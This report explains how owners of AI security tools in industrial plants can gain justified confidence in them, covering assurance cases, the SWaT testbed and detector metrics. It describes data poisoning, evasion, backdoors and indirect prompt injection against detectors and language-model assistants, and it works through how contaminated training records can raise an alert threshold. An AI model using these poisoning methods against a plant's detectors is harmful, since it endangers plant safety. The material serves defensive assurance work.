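# Assurance of AI security tools in industrial environments

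## Industrial control systems and the AI tools that monitor them

AI security tools for industry are programs that use a learned model to detect, rank or explain possible attacks on a plant such as a waterworks, a refinery or a power station. Assurance of such a tool means confidence, justified by evidence, that it does what its makers or owners claim under stated conditions. The people who defend a plant mostly monitor it through screens, so their situational awareness (their understanding of what equipment is in the plant, what state it is in and what is happening to it) depends on the data and software behind those screens.

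The plant runs on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes. IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* describes the main parts. Sensors turn a temperature, a pressure, a flow or the height of liquid in a tank into an electrical or digital signal. Controllers are industrial computers that read those signals, run an engineer's program and send commands. A common type is the programmable logic controller (PLC). Actuators carry out the commands by moving a valve or starting a motor. A supervisory system above the controllers gathers data from many of them and displays it on operator screens, where a person can stop a pump or change a setpoint (the target value for, say, a tank level). The historian is the database of the plant's past sensor readings and control events, and is the obvious place to look for training data.

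Engineers commonly sort this equipment into the levels of the Purdue model, which runs from the physical process at the bottom to the business offices at the top. In joint guidance with agencies from five other countries, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) used these levels to show where AI fits.

| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses in the joint guidance |
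|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers | Small pre-trained models, for example for local anomaly detection |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks and ordinary information technology (IT) | Threat detection across OT and IT data, language models |

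The agencies place predictive models mostly at Levels 0 to 3 and language models at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. They also advise owners to push data from the OT network to the AI system, so that it needs no persistent connection into the network. The table includes potential uses as well as established ones, so it does not show where tools are deployed.

Availability and physical safety come first in a plant, whereas an office can usually manage without email for an hour while someone installs a patch. Dragos' *Building AI for OT Security*, a vendor's account but an uncontroversial one on this point, describes continuous processes in which a stoppage can cost millions of dollars or create a hazard, and a delay of milliseconds can disrupt control. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reported on a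 poll of nearly 700 professionals by the SANS Institute, a cyber security training and research body. In the poll, 72% said that incidents had led to downtime, and the share reporting an effect on safety had risen from 8% to 13% in a year. A false alarm from a security tool can therefore do damage if it leads someone to shut down a healthy process.

### Three kinds of tool

A process-measurement detector uses the same data that operators see: levels, flows, pressures, and the states of pumps and valves. It is an anomaly detector, a model that learns normal behaviour and gives a high score to data that departs from it. Many such models predict the next readings from the last few minutes of data and use the gap between prediction and measurement as the score. If the inlet valve is open and the outlet pump is off but the tank level does not change, the gap grows. The method is useful because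 physics links the readings, so anyone who falsifies one may have to falsify several others to match. However, the score does not identify the cause of an anomaly, and a jammed sensor can look much like a forged reading. These detectors usually get their data from the historian at Level 3, although some newer controllers can run a small model themselves.

Network detectors monitor the messages that pass between devices. They typically receive a copy of the traffic from network switches around Levels 2 and 3, so they cannot delay a command. The detector learns the normal pattern of which devices exchange messages, in what protocol and how often. It also uses the traffic to build an asset inventory, a list of the plant's controllers, workstations and other devices and the connections between them. This inventory is useful in itself, since an analyst can do little with an alert about a device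 that nobody knew was there. Coverage is lower closer to the physical process. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a SANS survey of 330 professionals, found that 49% had OT-specific detection, with or without AI. Only 20% reported full visibility at Level 3, and 10% at Level 2.

Language-model assistants come last in the chain. They take in alerts, logs or traffic records and write classifications, summaries or advice for analysts. Dragos, which sells OT monitoring software, has described plans for an assistant that would combine the company's threat research with data streams from a customer's plant and let analysts ask questions in ordinary language. The company wants it to help people trained in IT security work as entry-level OT analysts. The intended user is therefore new to industrial equipment and badly placed to notice when a summary is wrong. Assistants of this type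 normally belong at Levels 4 and 5. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn owners against using language models for safety decisions because the models can fabricate plausible but false answers.

### How widely plants use them

Nobody has a good count of how widely AI is used in operational technology (OT). In 2024 it was still largely experimental, according to the SANS Institute's *2024 ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey Reveals Significant Progress* (2024). Several surveys for 2026 differ by a factor of two.

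Two surveys give different figures for AI use in operational technology (OT) security. The lower figures come from Takepoint Research, an analyst firm whose survey sponsors included two security vendors. In Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), 33.8% of respondents reported using AI for threat detection and alerting, 31.5% for network monitoring and anomaly detection, 24.5% to support the security operations centre (the analyst team) and 22.2% for incident response and triage (sorting alerts by urgency). Only 7.9% had deployed AI for several OT security functions. The higher figures come from Honeywell, which makes industrial control equipment. Trend's *Honeywell: 99% expect AI to shape OT cybersecurity in next 2-3 years* puts AI-enabled threat detection at 72%, continuous monitoring at 68% and asset inventory at 59%, although only 23% reported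 autonomous detection.

Part of the gap may lie in the wording. "AI-enabled" can cover a commercial product whose owner has never thought about its learned component, while a question about deploying AI may lead people to count only deliberate projects. The two surveys also drew on different respondents, and both had backers with something to sell. Other polls tend to find low adoption. In the SANS poll that Muncaster reported, 33% were deploying AI or automation to cover possible staff shortages, most often for real-time threat and anomaly detection. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) covers a survey of more than 1,600 leaders by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. In that survey, 19% used AI across four or more operational areas, which include maintenance and process optimisation as well as security.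 Just over half still sorted alerts by hand or by a standard severity score.

Detection is the most common security use of AI in every survey that ranks the uses, and at least a substantial minority of plants probably have some form of it. None of the surveys separates detectors that read process measurements from detectors that read network traffic, and none counts language-model assistants. Takepoint's figures for analyst support and triage come closest to such a count, but those jobs do not require a language model.

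### From the tank to the analyst

For example, a raw-water tank at the head of a treatment works might be filled to 60% of its height. A level sensor at the top measures the surface, and a transmitter filters and scales the measurement into a standard signal. The controller reads the signal, compares it with the limits in its program and leaves the inlet valve open. It also sends the value across the control network to the supervisory system, and the operator screen shows 60%. A network detector observes the message in transit and records its sender, receiver and time. The historian stores the value with a time stamp, alongside the readings from every other instrument on the site.

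The process-measurement detector reads the water level from the historian, or from a copy that the plant has sent to another network. Its forecast was 72%, because the valve has been open and the outlet pump off for half an hour. The gap between the forecast and the reading produces a high score, which triggers an alert. A language-model assistant combines the alert with the maintenance log and writes for the analyst that the level sensor is probably faulty, that there is no sign of intrusion and that the alert is low priority. By this point the water level has been represented as a signal, a number in a network message, a database row, a score and an English sentence, and an error at any stage carries through to all the later ones.

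Three places on this path matter most for assurance, because there the tool can mislead even if every device and cable works as designed:

- **Training data.** The model's picture of normal operation came from old historian records. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of such records so that the model behaves wrongly later.
- **Model behaviour on live inputs.** A soundly trained model can still misjudge today's readings, either because someone has altered them to escape detection (evasion) or because the plant has changed since training (drift).
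- **Generated outputs.** The assistant's text can be wrong although the alert behind it was right. One cause is prompt injection, in which material that a language model reads contains text that the model follows as an instruction.

Just over a third of Takepoint's respondents had controls meant to protect AI tools against manipulation, adversarial inputs or a compromised supplier, and 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that respondents to a separate SANS survey about AI threats saw a lack of skills and doubts about trustworthiness as the main limits on using AI for defence, and that hardly anyone blamed poor data quality.

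### Counting a detector's errors

An anomaly detector produces a score and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold, which someone has to choose. A false positive is an alert on normal operation, and a missed attack is one whose score stays below the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false positives, and no setting removes this trade-off.

Two ratios describe the result. Precision is the share of alerts that were real attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that produced an alert. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

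F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and is low whenever either ratio is low. The invented example below shows the same detector's scores at two thresholds on 10,000 one-minute records, 100 of which fall during attacks.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attack records caught | 80 | 60 |
| Attack records missed | 20 | 40 |
| False positives | 120 | 20 |
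| Normal records passed without alert | 9,780 | 9,880 |
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| F1 score | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The high threshold has the higher F1 score but misses twice as many attack records as the low threshold. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but operators of a plant where one missed attack could overfill a chlorine tank may weigh them quite differently. Accuracy, the share of all records judged correctly, is an even worse guide because a detector that never raised an alert would score 99%, higher than the low threshold's 98.6%.

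Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If only 10 of the 10,000 records fall during attacks, and the low threshold and its error rates stay the same, the detector catches 8 of the 10 and still raises about 121 false alarms. Precision drops from 0.40 to about 0.06, although the model has not changed. CISA and ASD's ACSC accordingly want operators to know how a tool's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. A precision figure or F1 score from a test with frequent attacks will not hold for a plant that sees one attack in several years.

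### The SWaT test plant

Much of the research on process-measurement detectors relies on one installation, the Secure Water Treatment plant (SWaT). Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design use this working model of a water treatment facility for security experiments. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (Umer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: intake of raw water, chemical dosing, ultrafiltration, dechlorination, reverse osmosis, and a last stage that distributes the treated water and flushes the filters. The plant produces about five gallons a minute. The first stage has a raw-water tank with a level sensor on top, an inlet valve and an outlet pump, much like the tank in the example above.

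The SWaT dataset records 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days during which the university's engineers carried out 36 attacks of their own design. Many studies use it mainly because researchers can train a detector on the normal days, run it on the attack days and compare their results with those of other studies. The water, pumps and controllers are real, the attacks are documented, and very few commercial plant owners would allow outsiders to carry out such attacks and publish the data.

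The same features limit what a good score on SWaT can prove. The plant is far smaller than one that serves a city. Thirty-six attacks in four days is nine a day, which inflates precision for the reason just given. The total number of attacks is still small because designing them by hand was slow, and Umer and colleagues report that some designs missed their intended effect or had none. They also found normal records mixed in with the attack data, which made it harder to tell which readings belonged to an attack.

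A week of normal operation is also short. It does not cover seasonal changes, ageing pumps or controller replacements, and some ordinary events are rare within it. In the records that Umer and colleagues analysed, one pump ran for only 3,164 of the 410,400 seconds, less than 1% of the time, so a model has little chance to learn what normal operation looks like when that pump is on. The 51 columns hold sensor values and equipment states, so results on them are evidence about detectors that read process measurements. These results give no direct evidence about tools that read network traffic, or about whether an assistant's summary of an alert is true.

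## Why network and endpoint protection is not assurance

A detector's F1 score on SWaT is a test result. A plant owner who wants to rely on that detector must still show that the result applies to a different set of tanks and pumps. Assurance means the grounds for concluding that it does, and is a more exact term than "trust" or "security".

The final draft of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a standard on the vocabulary of assurance, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property of a system. It sets limits on the property's value and on the remaining uncertainty, for a given period and under stated conditions.

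A claim in this sense must be specific enough that someone could say what would make it false, and "Our detector is secure" is not. In an invented example that does qualify, the owner claims that "from April to September, with both outlet pumps in service, the detector raises an alert within five minutes in at least 90% of trials in which a tester shifts the level reading by ten percentage points." The owner would add how sure the testers are of the 90%, which depends on how many trials they ran. If a pump goes out for repair in June, the claim stops applying until the pump is back in service.

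Other definitions of assurance are narrower. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several in its glossary, including confidence that a system's security controls are effective. By that definition, a well-tested firewall gives a plant assurance about the firewall, but not about whether the detector behind it raises the right alerts.

### The assurance case

An assurance case sets out a claim, an argument and the evidence in a form an outsider can audit. The evidence may include results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. NIST's glossary entry for *assurance case* also calls for explicit assumptions, so that a reader can see which parts of the argument rest on no evidence.

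ISO/IEC/IEEE requires the argument to be sound, not just valid. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if the premises are also true. Suppose an owner argues that any detector that scores high on SWaT will find forged readings at this waterworks, that this detector scores high on SWaT, and that it will therefore find them. The argument is valid, but the first premise has little support, given the points above about the size of the plant and the number of attacks. Setting out the argument makes the weak premise easy to find. The standard also uses the term "undeveloped argument" for a placeholder that someone still has to fill in.

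Protection, testing, compliance and certification can all contribute to an assurance case, and each is easy to mistake for one. A firewall in front of the historian is protection, because it limits who can change the tank's records. Testing produces evidence, but only about the conditions the tester included. Compliance means that an organisation meets a list of requirements, so it provides evidence about the detector only where those requirements cover it. Certification means that an outside body attests to compliance. ISO/IEC's *Information technology*, a framework for security assurance, covers ways to structure evidence and arguments for certification, so assurance and certification overlap. Still, a supplier can deserve a certificate for careful software development without ever having compared the detector's alerts with a real tank.

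### The argument by premises

The case for separate evidence about an AI security tool has four premises:

1. The output of a learned tool depends on its data and its parameters (the numbers that training sets inside the model) as well as on its code.
2. Network and endpoint controls check access, software and permitted traffic. They do not check whether permitted data is true.
3. A tool can therefore pass every such control and still mislead.
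4. Analysts act on the tool's output.

The conclusion is that the tool needs evidence of its own, beyond the evidence that its surroundings are secure.

The first premise is partly true of older equipment too. A simple high-level alarm also depends on data and will respond wrongly to a false reading. But an engineer can tell from the rule "alarm above 90%" how it will respond to any reading, whereas nobody can tell that from the thousands of parameters in a neural network. Two waterworks can also run identical detector code and get different alerts, because each model was trained on its own plant's historical data. Checking the software version therefore reveals less than it would for a conventional program.

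The second premise has a long history in security research. *Veracity, Plausibility, and Reputation* states that when someone submits false data to an infrastructure, "false data will be delivered securely". An infrastructure security service's job ends once the data reaches the application. The paper proposes veracity, roughly the truth of the data, as a security property in its own right. Some industrial firewalls read message contents and can block a command that would set a value outside a safe range. This check is useful, but it would not catch a false reading of 60%, which is well inside the range.

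Premise 3 follows from the first two. Premise 4 is a matter of degree, since an analyst may ignore a tool or check everything it produces. ISO/IEC/IEEE makes the related point that the more people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds for confidence they need. An experimental detector needs very little assurance if nobody reads its alerts, but much more if it determines which alerts the night shift looks at.

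### Attacks at each stage of a model's life

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for NIST, classifies deliberate attacks on learned models by type of AI system, stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It separates predictive AI, which includes most detectors, from generative AI, which includes language-model assistants. The table lists the main attacks by stage, and its last column applies each one to a plant.

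| Stage | Attack | What the attacker needs to control | Possible effect on a plant's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data poisoning | Part of the training data, sometimes its labels | The detector learns attack readings as normal |
| Training or supply | Model poisoning | The model's parameters or a supplier's code | A fault arrives inside an approved product |
| Training and deployment | Backdoor poisoning | Usually both training data and live inputs | The detector misjudges any input with a chosen pattern |
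| Deployment | Evasion | Live inputs | An attack gets a normal score |
| Deployment | Privacy attacks | Often only the ability to query the model | Details of the plant's data or the model leak out |
| Deployment (generative AI) | Indirect prompt injection | Text that the model will read | The assistant's summary follows the attacker's text |

Poisoning and evasion occur at different stages because poisoning targets the training data and evasion targets the inputs to a running detector. Inspecting current traffic cannot show whether someone poisoned the detector's original training data before it was deployed. Evasion can succeed even if the training was sound. Evidence from one stage therefore does not carry over to the next.

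Vassilev and colleagues note that owners often retrain industrial attack detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with drift. An attacker who can influence that data while it is being collected may teach the detector to accept a corrupted sensor's signals, so that a later attack goes unnoticed. Even thorough testing on delivery would only provide evidence about the model before it was retrained.

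The classification deliberately excludes conventional attacks on the computers that host a model, which it leaves to other taxonomies, and design flaws that cause errors without an attacker. Assurance has to cover both, because a design flaw can mislead an analyst as badly as an attack can.

### Testing the premises on three cases

Suppose the level sensor on the raw-water tank sticks at 60% while the tank fills to 85%. The sensor is the one the owner installed, it reports to the right controller in the right protocol, and nobody alters the message in transit. The historian therefore stores a false value with a correct record of its source. Control Global's *Process sensor cyber issues have contributed to catastrophic events*, a trade blog post, describes the malicious version, in which someone compromises a sensor before its signal reaches the converter that puts it on the Ethernet network.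 Packet capture and historian review then both work from bad data.

The second premise holds fully here. The third needs more care, because a process-measurement detector exists partly to catch readings that are inconsistent with the state of nearby valves and pumps, and it may well succeed where every network control has failed. Only a test of the model can establish whether it does. For example, if the same sensor also stuck occasionally during the training period, a flat level reading beside an open valve may look normal to the model.

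A correctly signed model can be wrong without any attacker. For example, a supplier might train a detector on six months of historian data, including three weeks when a valve was leaking. The supplier signs the finished file, and the plant's server checks the signature before loading it. The check shows that the file came from the supplier and hasn't been changed since, but not whether the model has learned to treat the leak as part of normal operation, which it may have. How many wrong records it takes to do real damage would have to be measured. The case against treating intrusion controls as assurance is strongest here, because there was no intrusion for them to find.

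An approved vendor feed can carry wrong labels. This matters for tools that sort files or alerts into known types, because they learn from examples that someone has labeled harmful or harmless. Vassilev and colleagues describe an incident on VirusTotal, a threat intelligence service, in which attackers submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform to make the service misclassify the family. A subscriber who trained a tool on the resulting labels would have received them from a legitimate supplier over an approved connection, and encrypting that connection would not have corrected them.

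VirusTotal deals mainly with ordinary computers, and the other real poisoning incidents in the NIST report involved a chatbot and an email spam filter. None took place in an industrial plant. These incidents show that the route exists, but not how often anyone has used it against the feeds that plants buy. The VirusTotal case also applies less to anomaly detectors that learn only from unlabelled normal data.

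### Zones, conduits and the claim of little risk

The best-known standards for industrial security are the ISA/IEC 62443 series, developed by the International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Two of their central concepts are zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, such as the controllers for chlorine dosing. A conduit is a communication path between zones, with rules about what may pass along it. The owner lists the communication the plant needs and blocks everything else. In the waterworks, one conduit might carry readings from the historian to the detector and another might carry alerts to the analysts, with no path from the detector to the internet.

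Network and endpoint protection does a lot to secure AI tools, as it does for other systems. Someone with a stolen office password cannot reach the historian to rewrite the training data. A detector with an undisclosed connection to its supplier cannot use that connection. Fewer people can send queries to the model, which makes several of the attacks in the table harder. Vassilev and colleagues recommend access controls on training data as one defence against targeted poisoning.

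In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, argues that a plant following ISA/IEC 62443 should have "little risk from embedded AI" because the owner has to allow each communication explicitly. An embedded AI component that tries to communicate outside its zone would therefore fail. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial control equipment, similarly argues in the article that AI does not fundamentally change how a plant should manage its cyber security. The article also cites IBM survey figures that seem to support them. 13% of the organisations surveyed reported breaches of AI models or applications, and 97% of those that did lacked proper AI access controls.

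Reynolds is right that an AI component communicating where it should not is a risk, and it was a reasonable focus for an article about where manufacturers' data goes and who can see it. But his reason does not apply to the stuck sensor, the leaking valve or the mislabelled feed. In each case, the false data travels along a conduit that the owner opened on purpose because the tool cannot work without it. The IBM figures do not help much either, because they count breaches, and a detector that has learned to treat a leak as normal has not been breached.

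Thermos (2026), in *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?*, points out that the series covers risk assessment, secure development, security levels and the division of responsibilities between suppliers and owners, as well as rules about traffic. He calls it a foundation for AI assurance that helps an owner decide where a model, its data and its update path belong in the plant's security architecture, but he thinks AI-specific validation is still necessary. His view seems right. An owner with good zones and conduits can cite them in an assurance case as evidence that few people could have altered the training data, but the case still needs other evidence that the data was correct.

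### Three more objections

In information security, integrity usually means that nobody has altered the data without permission, and the stuck sensor's false 60% reading meets that standard. *Cyber-physical systems security* (Gollmann and Krotofil, 2016) argues for this reason that confidentiality, integrity and availability are not enough where computers control physical processes. It calls for systems to check their inputs for veracity, and for control algorithms that can cope with some hostile interference. Plant engineers may see such checks as ordinary data integrity under a new name, and they have a point, because instrument technicians were calibrating sensors and comparing flows with levels long before anyone trained a model on the results. A technician with a dipstick may supply better evidence about the stuck sensor than a machine-learning specialist.

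Whether "integrity" includes truth is a matter of definition, but even the broader definition covers only half of the problem, because a tool can produce wrong output from true input. A model can give a misleading score to true readings if they come from an operating mode that was absent from its training data. A language-model assistant can write a false sentence about a correct alert, which better data would not have prevented.

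A harder objection is that an attacker with enough access to alter plant data could simply open a valve, and so has little reason to confuse a detector. Vassilev and colleagues partly agree, writing that poisoning requires control over the training process and is therefore difficult to carry out in the real world. Where one administrator account manages both the historian and the controllers, the objection is close to decisive, and the owner should next spend money on securing that account.

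However, attackers usually gain only partial access. Someone who can edit old historian records cannot necessarily command a pump. The people behind the VirusTotal incident only needed to be able to submit files, not control the service. Intrusion detectors are meant for the period after an attacker has gained some access but before the damage is done, so an owner who assumes that such an attacker has already won has no reason to buy one. The objection also does not cover contamination by mistake or drift, which involves no attacker.

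The last objection, that assurance cannot prove a tool secure, is correct. *System Assurance (glossary)*, an entry in the systems engineering reference SEBoK, quotes a 2010 NATO definition that requires justified confidence that a system is "free of exploitable vulnerabilities". No machine-learning tool in common use could fully meet that definition. Cryptographers can prove some of their algorithms secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Most defences stay in use because they appear to work in practice, and researchers have often broken them later. Formal verification can establish some limits on how a neural network responds to altered inputs, but it takes a lot of computation and scales poorly.

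The ISO/IEC/IEEE definition requires only grounds for confidence in a claim with stated limits and conditions. Engineers treat pressure vessels and bridges the same way. If tests show that a detector finds nine in ten forged level readings in summer, plenty of doubt remains, but the owner can decide whether to keep a person watching the tank. The danger is that a manager who reads only the cover of a thick assurance case may mistake it for proof. Recording the known doubts next to the claim partly guards against this.

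### Four kinds of evidence

Thermos's article, published in July 2026, includes a proposal for what the evidence should consist of. He writes for Palindrome Technologies, a company that sells security testing and certification, including certification against ISA/IEC 62443. The company's longer version, Palindrome Technologies' *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?* (2026), fills in the detail. The proposal has four parts:

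- **Architecture and control verification** asks whether the plant's security design includes the AI tool at all. Assessors look at data flows, access rights, stored models, update paths, logs and dependence on suppliers.
- **Operational behaviour validation** asks whether the tool does its job under realistic process conditions. It also covers whether operators can see how uncertain an output is and what it assumes.
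- **Adversarial testing** asks whether someone can mislead or degrade the tool. Testers try corrupted or stale data, manipulated sensor values, abnormal process states, altered model files and, where relevant, hostile prompts.
- **Deployment assurance with continuous monitoring** asks whether the earlier findings still hold. The owner tracks drift, data quality, software updates and changes in how heavily operators rely on the tool.

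Conventional industrial security testing contributes mostly to the first part, by checking whether an intruder can get in, move between systems or change a configuration. The other three parts cover the tool's behaviour and would give an owner a chance of catching the problems in the three cases. A test with a frozen level reading would show whether the tool detects a stuck sensor. Validation on records from known-good operation might expose the learned leak, if someone thought to include them. Wrong labels from a vendor are harder to catch, because a test set that uses the same vendor's labels would repeat the error.

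Thermos also wants more evidence for tools with more authority. He separates advice, supervisory influence and autonomous action, and would let a tool move up a level only when its owner can show that it is dependable within defined conditions, that operators can challenge it and that a fallback exists. Most tools that rank or explain alerts would start as advisory tools, for which periodic review may be enough when the consequences are low. But an advisory tool can still do serious harm if it leads people to ignore a real attack, so its category alone is a poor guide to how much evidence it needs.

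Palindrome Technologies has a commercial interest in the proposal, since it sells the independent testing that the longer version repeatedly recommends. That does not make the advice wrong. The four parts fit the stages in the NIST taxonomy fairly well, and an owner could do much of the work without hiring anyone. But the proposal is untested. Neither version reports results from a plant that has tried it, or compares the errors it found with those that ordinary security testing would have found. The proposal also ties the required evidence to the consequences of failure but leaves the hardest decision to the owner, which is how many missed attacks or false alarms would be too many.

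## Training data and the learned picture of normal operation

Makers of process-measurement detectors usually train them only on records believed to be normal, because a plant has months of ordinary operation on file and few or no recorded attacks. If those records include abnormal operation, such as a leaking valve, the detector will learn it as normal, and the owner will see no error message.

### Poisoning, contamination, wrong labels and gaps

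Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data, either by editing stored records or by feeding false readings into a plant whose detector will later learn from them. Accidental contamination introduces equally bad records, for example when an engineer exports a month of data and forgets that a security team spent one afternoon of that month attacking the tank. A labelling error gives the wrong description to a record that may itself be accurate. Unrepresentative data leaves out some operating conditions, such as those in winter, even if every record is accurate and correctly labelled.

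Contamination and wrong labels overlap. A detector that trains only on normal data has no separate labels, so including a record in the training file amounts to labelling it normal. Abnormal data left in the file by mistake is therefore both contamination and wrongly labelled. The distinction matters more for a tool that sorts alerts into types, because an accurate record of an attack is useful training data for it unless someone labels the record "maintenance".

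For assurance, the more important difference is between accidental errors and deliberate tampering, because an attacker can adapt to the owner's checks. A check for readings outside the sensor's physical range will keep catching careless errors, but an attacker who knows about it will keep the false readings inside the range. Gaps need a different approach, because every record on file could be correct while others are missing. The owner has to compare the file with a list of what the plant does: each pump on and off, each season, cleaning cycles, and the start-up after a shutdown. This comparison would immediately expose the SWaT pump that ran for less than 1% of the recorded time.

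### How bad records get in

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) describes training files that engineers assemble from historian exports, archived sensor traces, alarm logs and operators' notes, using automated scripts to merge and clean the data. An error at any of these steps can reach the model.

A historian export can differ from what happened in the plant. Many historians save space by storing a reading only when it has changed by more than a set amount, and the export software fills in the values between. If the network was down for an hour, the export may show a straight line that doesn't match what happened in the tank. Someone who has broken into the historian can also change old values without changing the number of rows, so a count of records would not reveal the tampering.

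Errors in event windows are harder to notice. Suppose testers forge the level signal from 14:00 to 14:30, and an engineer later deletes that half hour from the export. If the clocks on the testers' laptop and the historian differ by seven minutes, then at one record a second, 420 attack records stay in the file as normal operation and 420 good records are lost. Even if the clocks agree, the tank may need another hour to return to its usual level, and somebody has to decide whether that hour counts as normal. Umer and colleagues found the reverse error in SWaT, where the attack data included normal records.

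A supplier may deliver a model that it trained partly on data from other customers' plants, including any mistakes in that data, and the owner often cannot inspect the records. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to agree on responsibilities with the AI system's maker, the equipment supplier and any integrator, so that owners would at least know whom to ask. IIoT World, a trade site, points out in an article sponsored by the security vendor OPSWAT that maintenance records, configuration data and exported datasets also move between vendors, engineers and plant systems, and can end up in a training set. It suggests that owners decide which sources may feed an AI tool and who approves a new one. The article includes no test of this advice, though it would take little effort to follow.

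Automatic retraining can make the effects of one week of bad data permanent. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection*, a 2026 paper on network intrusion, describes the main types of systems, which retrain from scratch on each new batch, adjust the existing model a little at a time, or generate their own labels when human labels are scarce. A model that labels its own training data can mislabel an example and then train on that label as if it were correct.

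One common safeguard is to retrain only on new data that raised no alert. This excludes obvious attacks but lets in any the detector missed. It can also exclude data the detector needs. If a new pump produces unfamiliar readings, they raise alerts and are left out of the training data, so the false alarms continue until a person intervenes.

### Twenty records and a cut-off

In an invented example, a detector has scored 1,000 clean training records, and its owner wants alerts on roughly the top 1% of scores. The owner sets the cut-off at the tenth-highest score, which is 3. The detector flags anything above that, so an attack that scores 8 raises an alert.

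Suppose 20 attack records, labelled normal, get into the training file. Each scores 8, higher than any clean record. The file now has 1,020 records, so the top 1% is still about ten records, but all ten are attack records.

| | Clean file | File with 20 attack records |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Tenth-highest score (the cut-off) | 3 | 8 |
| Later attack that scores 8 | Alert | No alert |

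The detector flags only scores above the cut-off, so it misses later attacks that score 8. Ten bad records among the 1,000 in the training file are enough to cause this, because the cut-off is the tenth-highest score. With only nine, the tenth-highest score would belong to a clean record and be below 8, so the detector would still flag those attacks. The failure is therefore abrupt, occurring once bad records fill the top 1% of the file. If an owner reduces false alarms by flagging only the top 0.1%, the cut-off becomes the highest score, and a single bad record is enough.

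The example keeps every score fixed. In practice, training on the 20 records would also change the model, which might learn the attack as normal and score it at 2 instead of 8. The owner can protect the cut-off by calculating it from a separate clean file, but the model will still have been trained on the attack.

### The Ontario Tech study

In a study published in August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues at Ontario Tech University in Canada measured that change in the model. They trained 11 detectors on normal records from SWaT, contaminated the training data in three ways and recorded how far each detector's F1 score fell. After cleaning, the dataset had 449,919 records of 44 measurements each, and 12.14% of the records were recorded during attacks. For ten of the detectors, the researchers randomly assigned 70% of the records to training, 15% to setting thresholds and 15% to the final test. The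 detectors learned only from the normal records in the training share.

Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records to the normal ones. If N is the number of clean normal records and p is the contamination budget, the number of records to add is

k = ⌊pN⌋

and the contaminated training set is

D_cont = D_clean ∪ S, with |S| = min(k, |A|)

where A is the pool of available attack records and S is a random sample from it. The brackets around pN mean rounding down. The added records make up k / (N + k) of the final set, so a budget of 10% gives a share of about 9.09%. For the detectors that used the full normal pool, N was about 277,000. A 1% budget was therefore roughly 2,770 records, or 46 minutes of attack data at one record a second.

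Similarity-targeted injection uses the same formula but picks the k attack records closest to the average of the clean data, because these are expected to blend in better. Feature noise alters k existing normal records by random amounts, with a standard deviation 0.15 times that of each measurement. The injection strategies represent an export with attack data left in it, and feature noise represents corruption of stored values.

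The researchers tested budgets of 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% and ran each configuration with three random seeds, giving 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones. They chose a new threshold for each contaminated model using the same clean, labelled validation data. The last column of the table shows the clean score minus the largest loss.

| Detector | What it scores | Clean F1 | Attack samples missed, clean data | Largest F1 loss | Lowest F1 |
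|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | Error in rebuilding a 30-record sequence | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 | 0.44 |
| Local Outlier Factor (LOF) | Density compared with that of 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detection (ABOD) | Spread of angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder (AE) | Error in rebuilding one record | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 | 0.20 |
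| One-class SVM | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Error after reduction to the main linear patterns | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 | 0.77 |
| Histogram score (HBOS) | Rarity of each measurement on its own | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based LOF | Distance from large clusters | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 | 0.57 |
| Isolation Forest | How quickly random splits separate a record | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 | 0.73 |
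| Minimum Covariance Determinant | Distance from a trimmed centre | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 | 0.60 |

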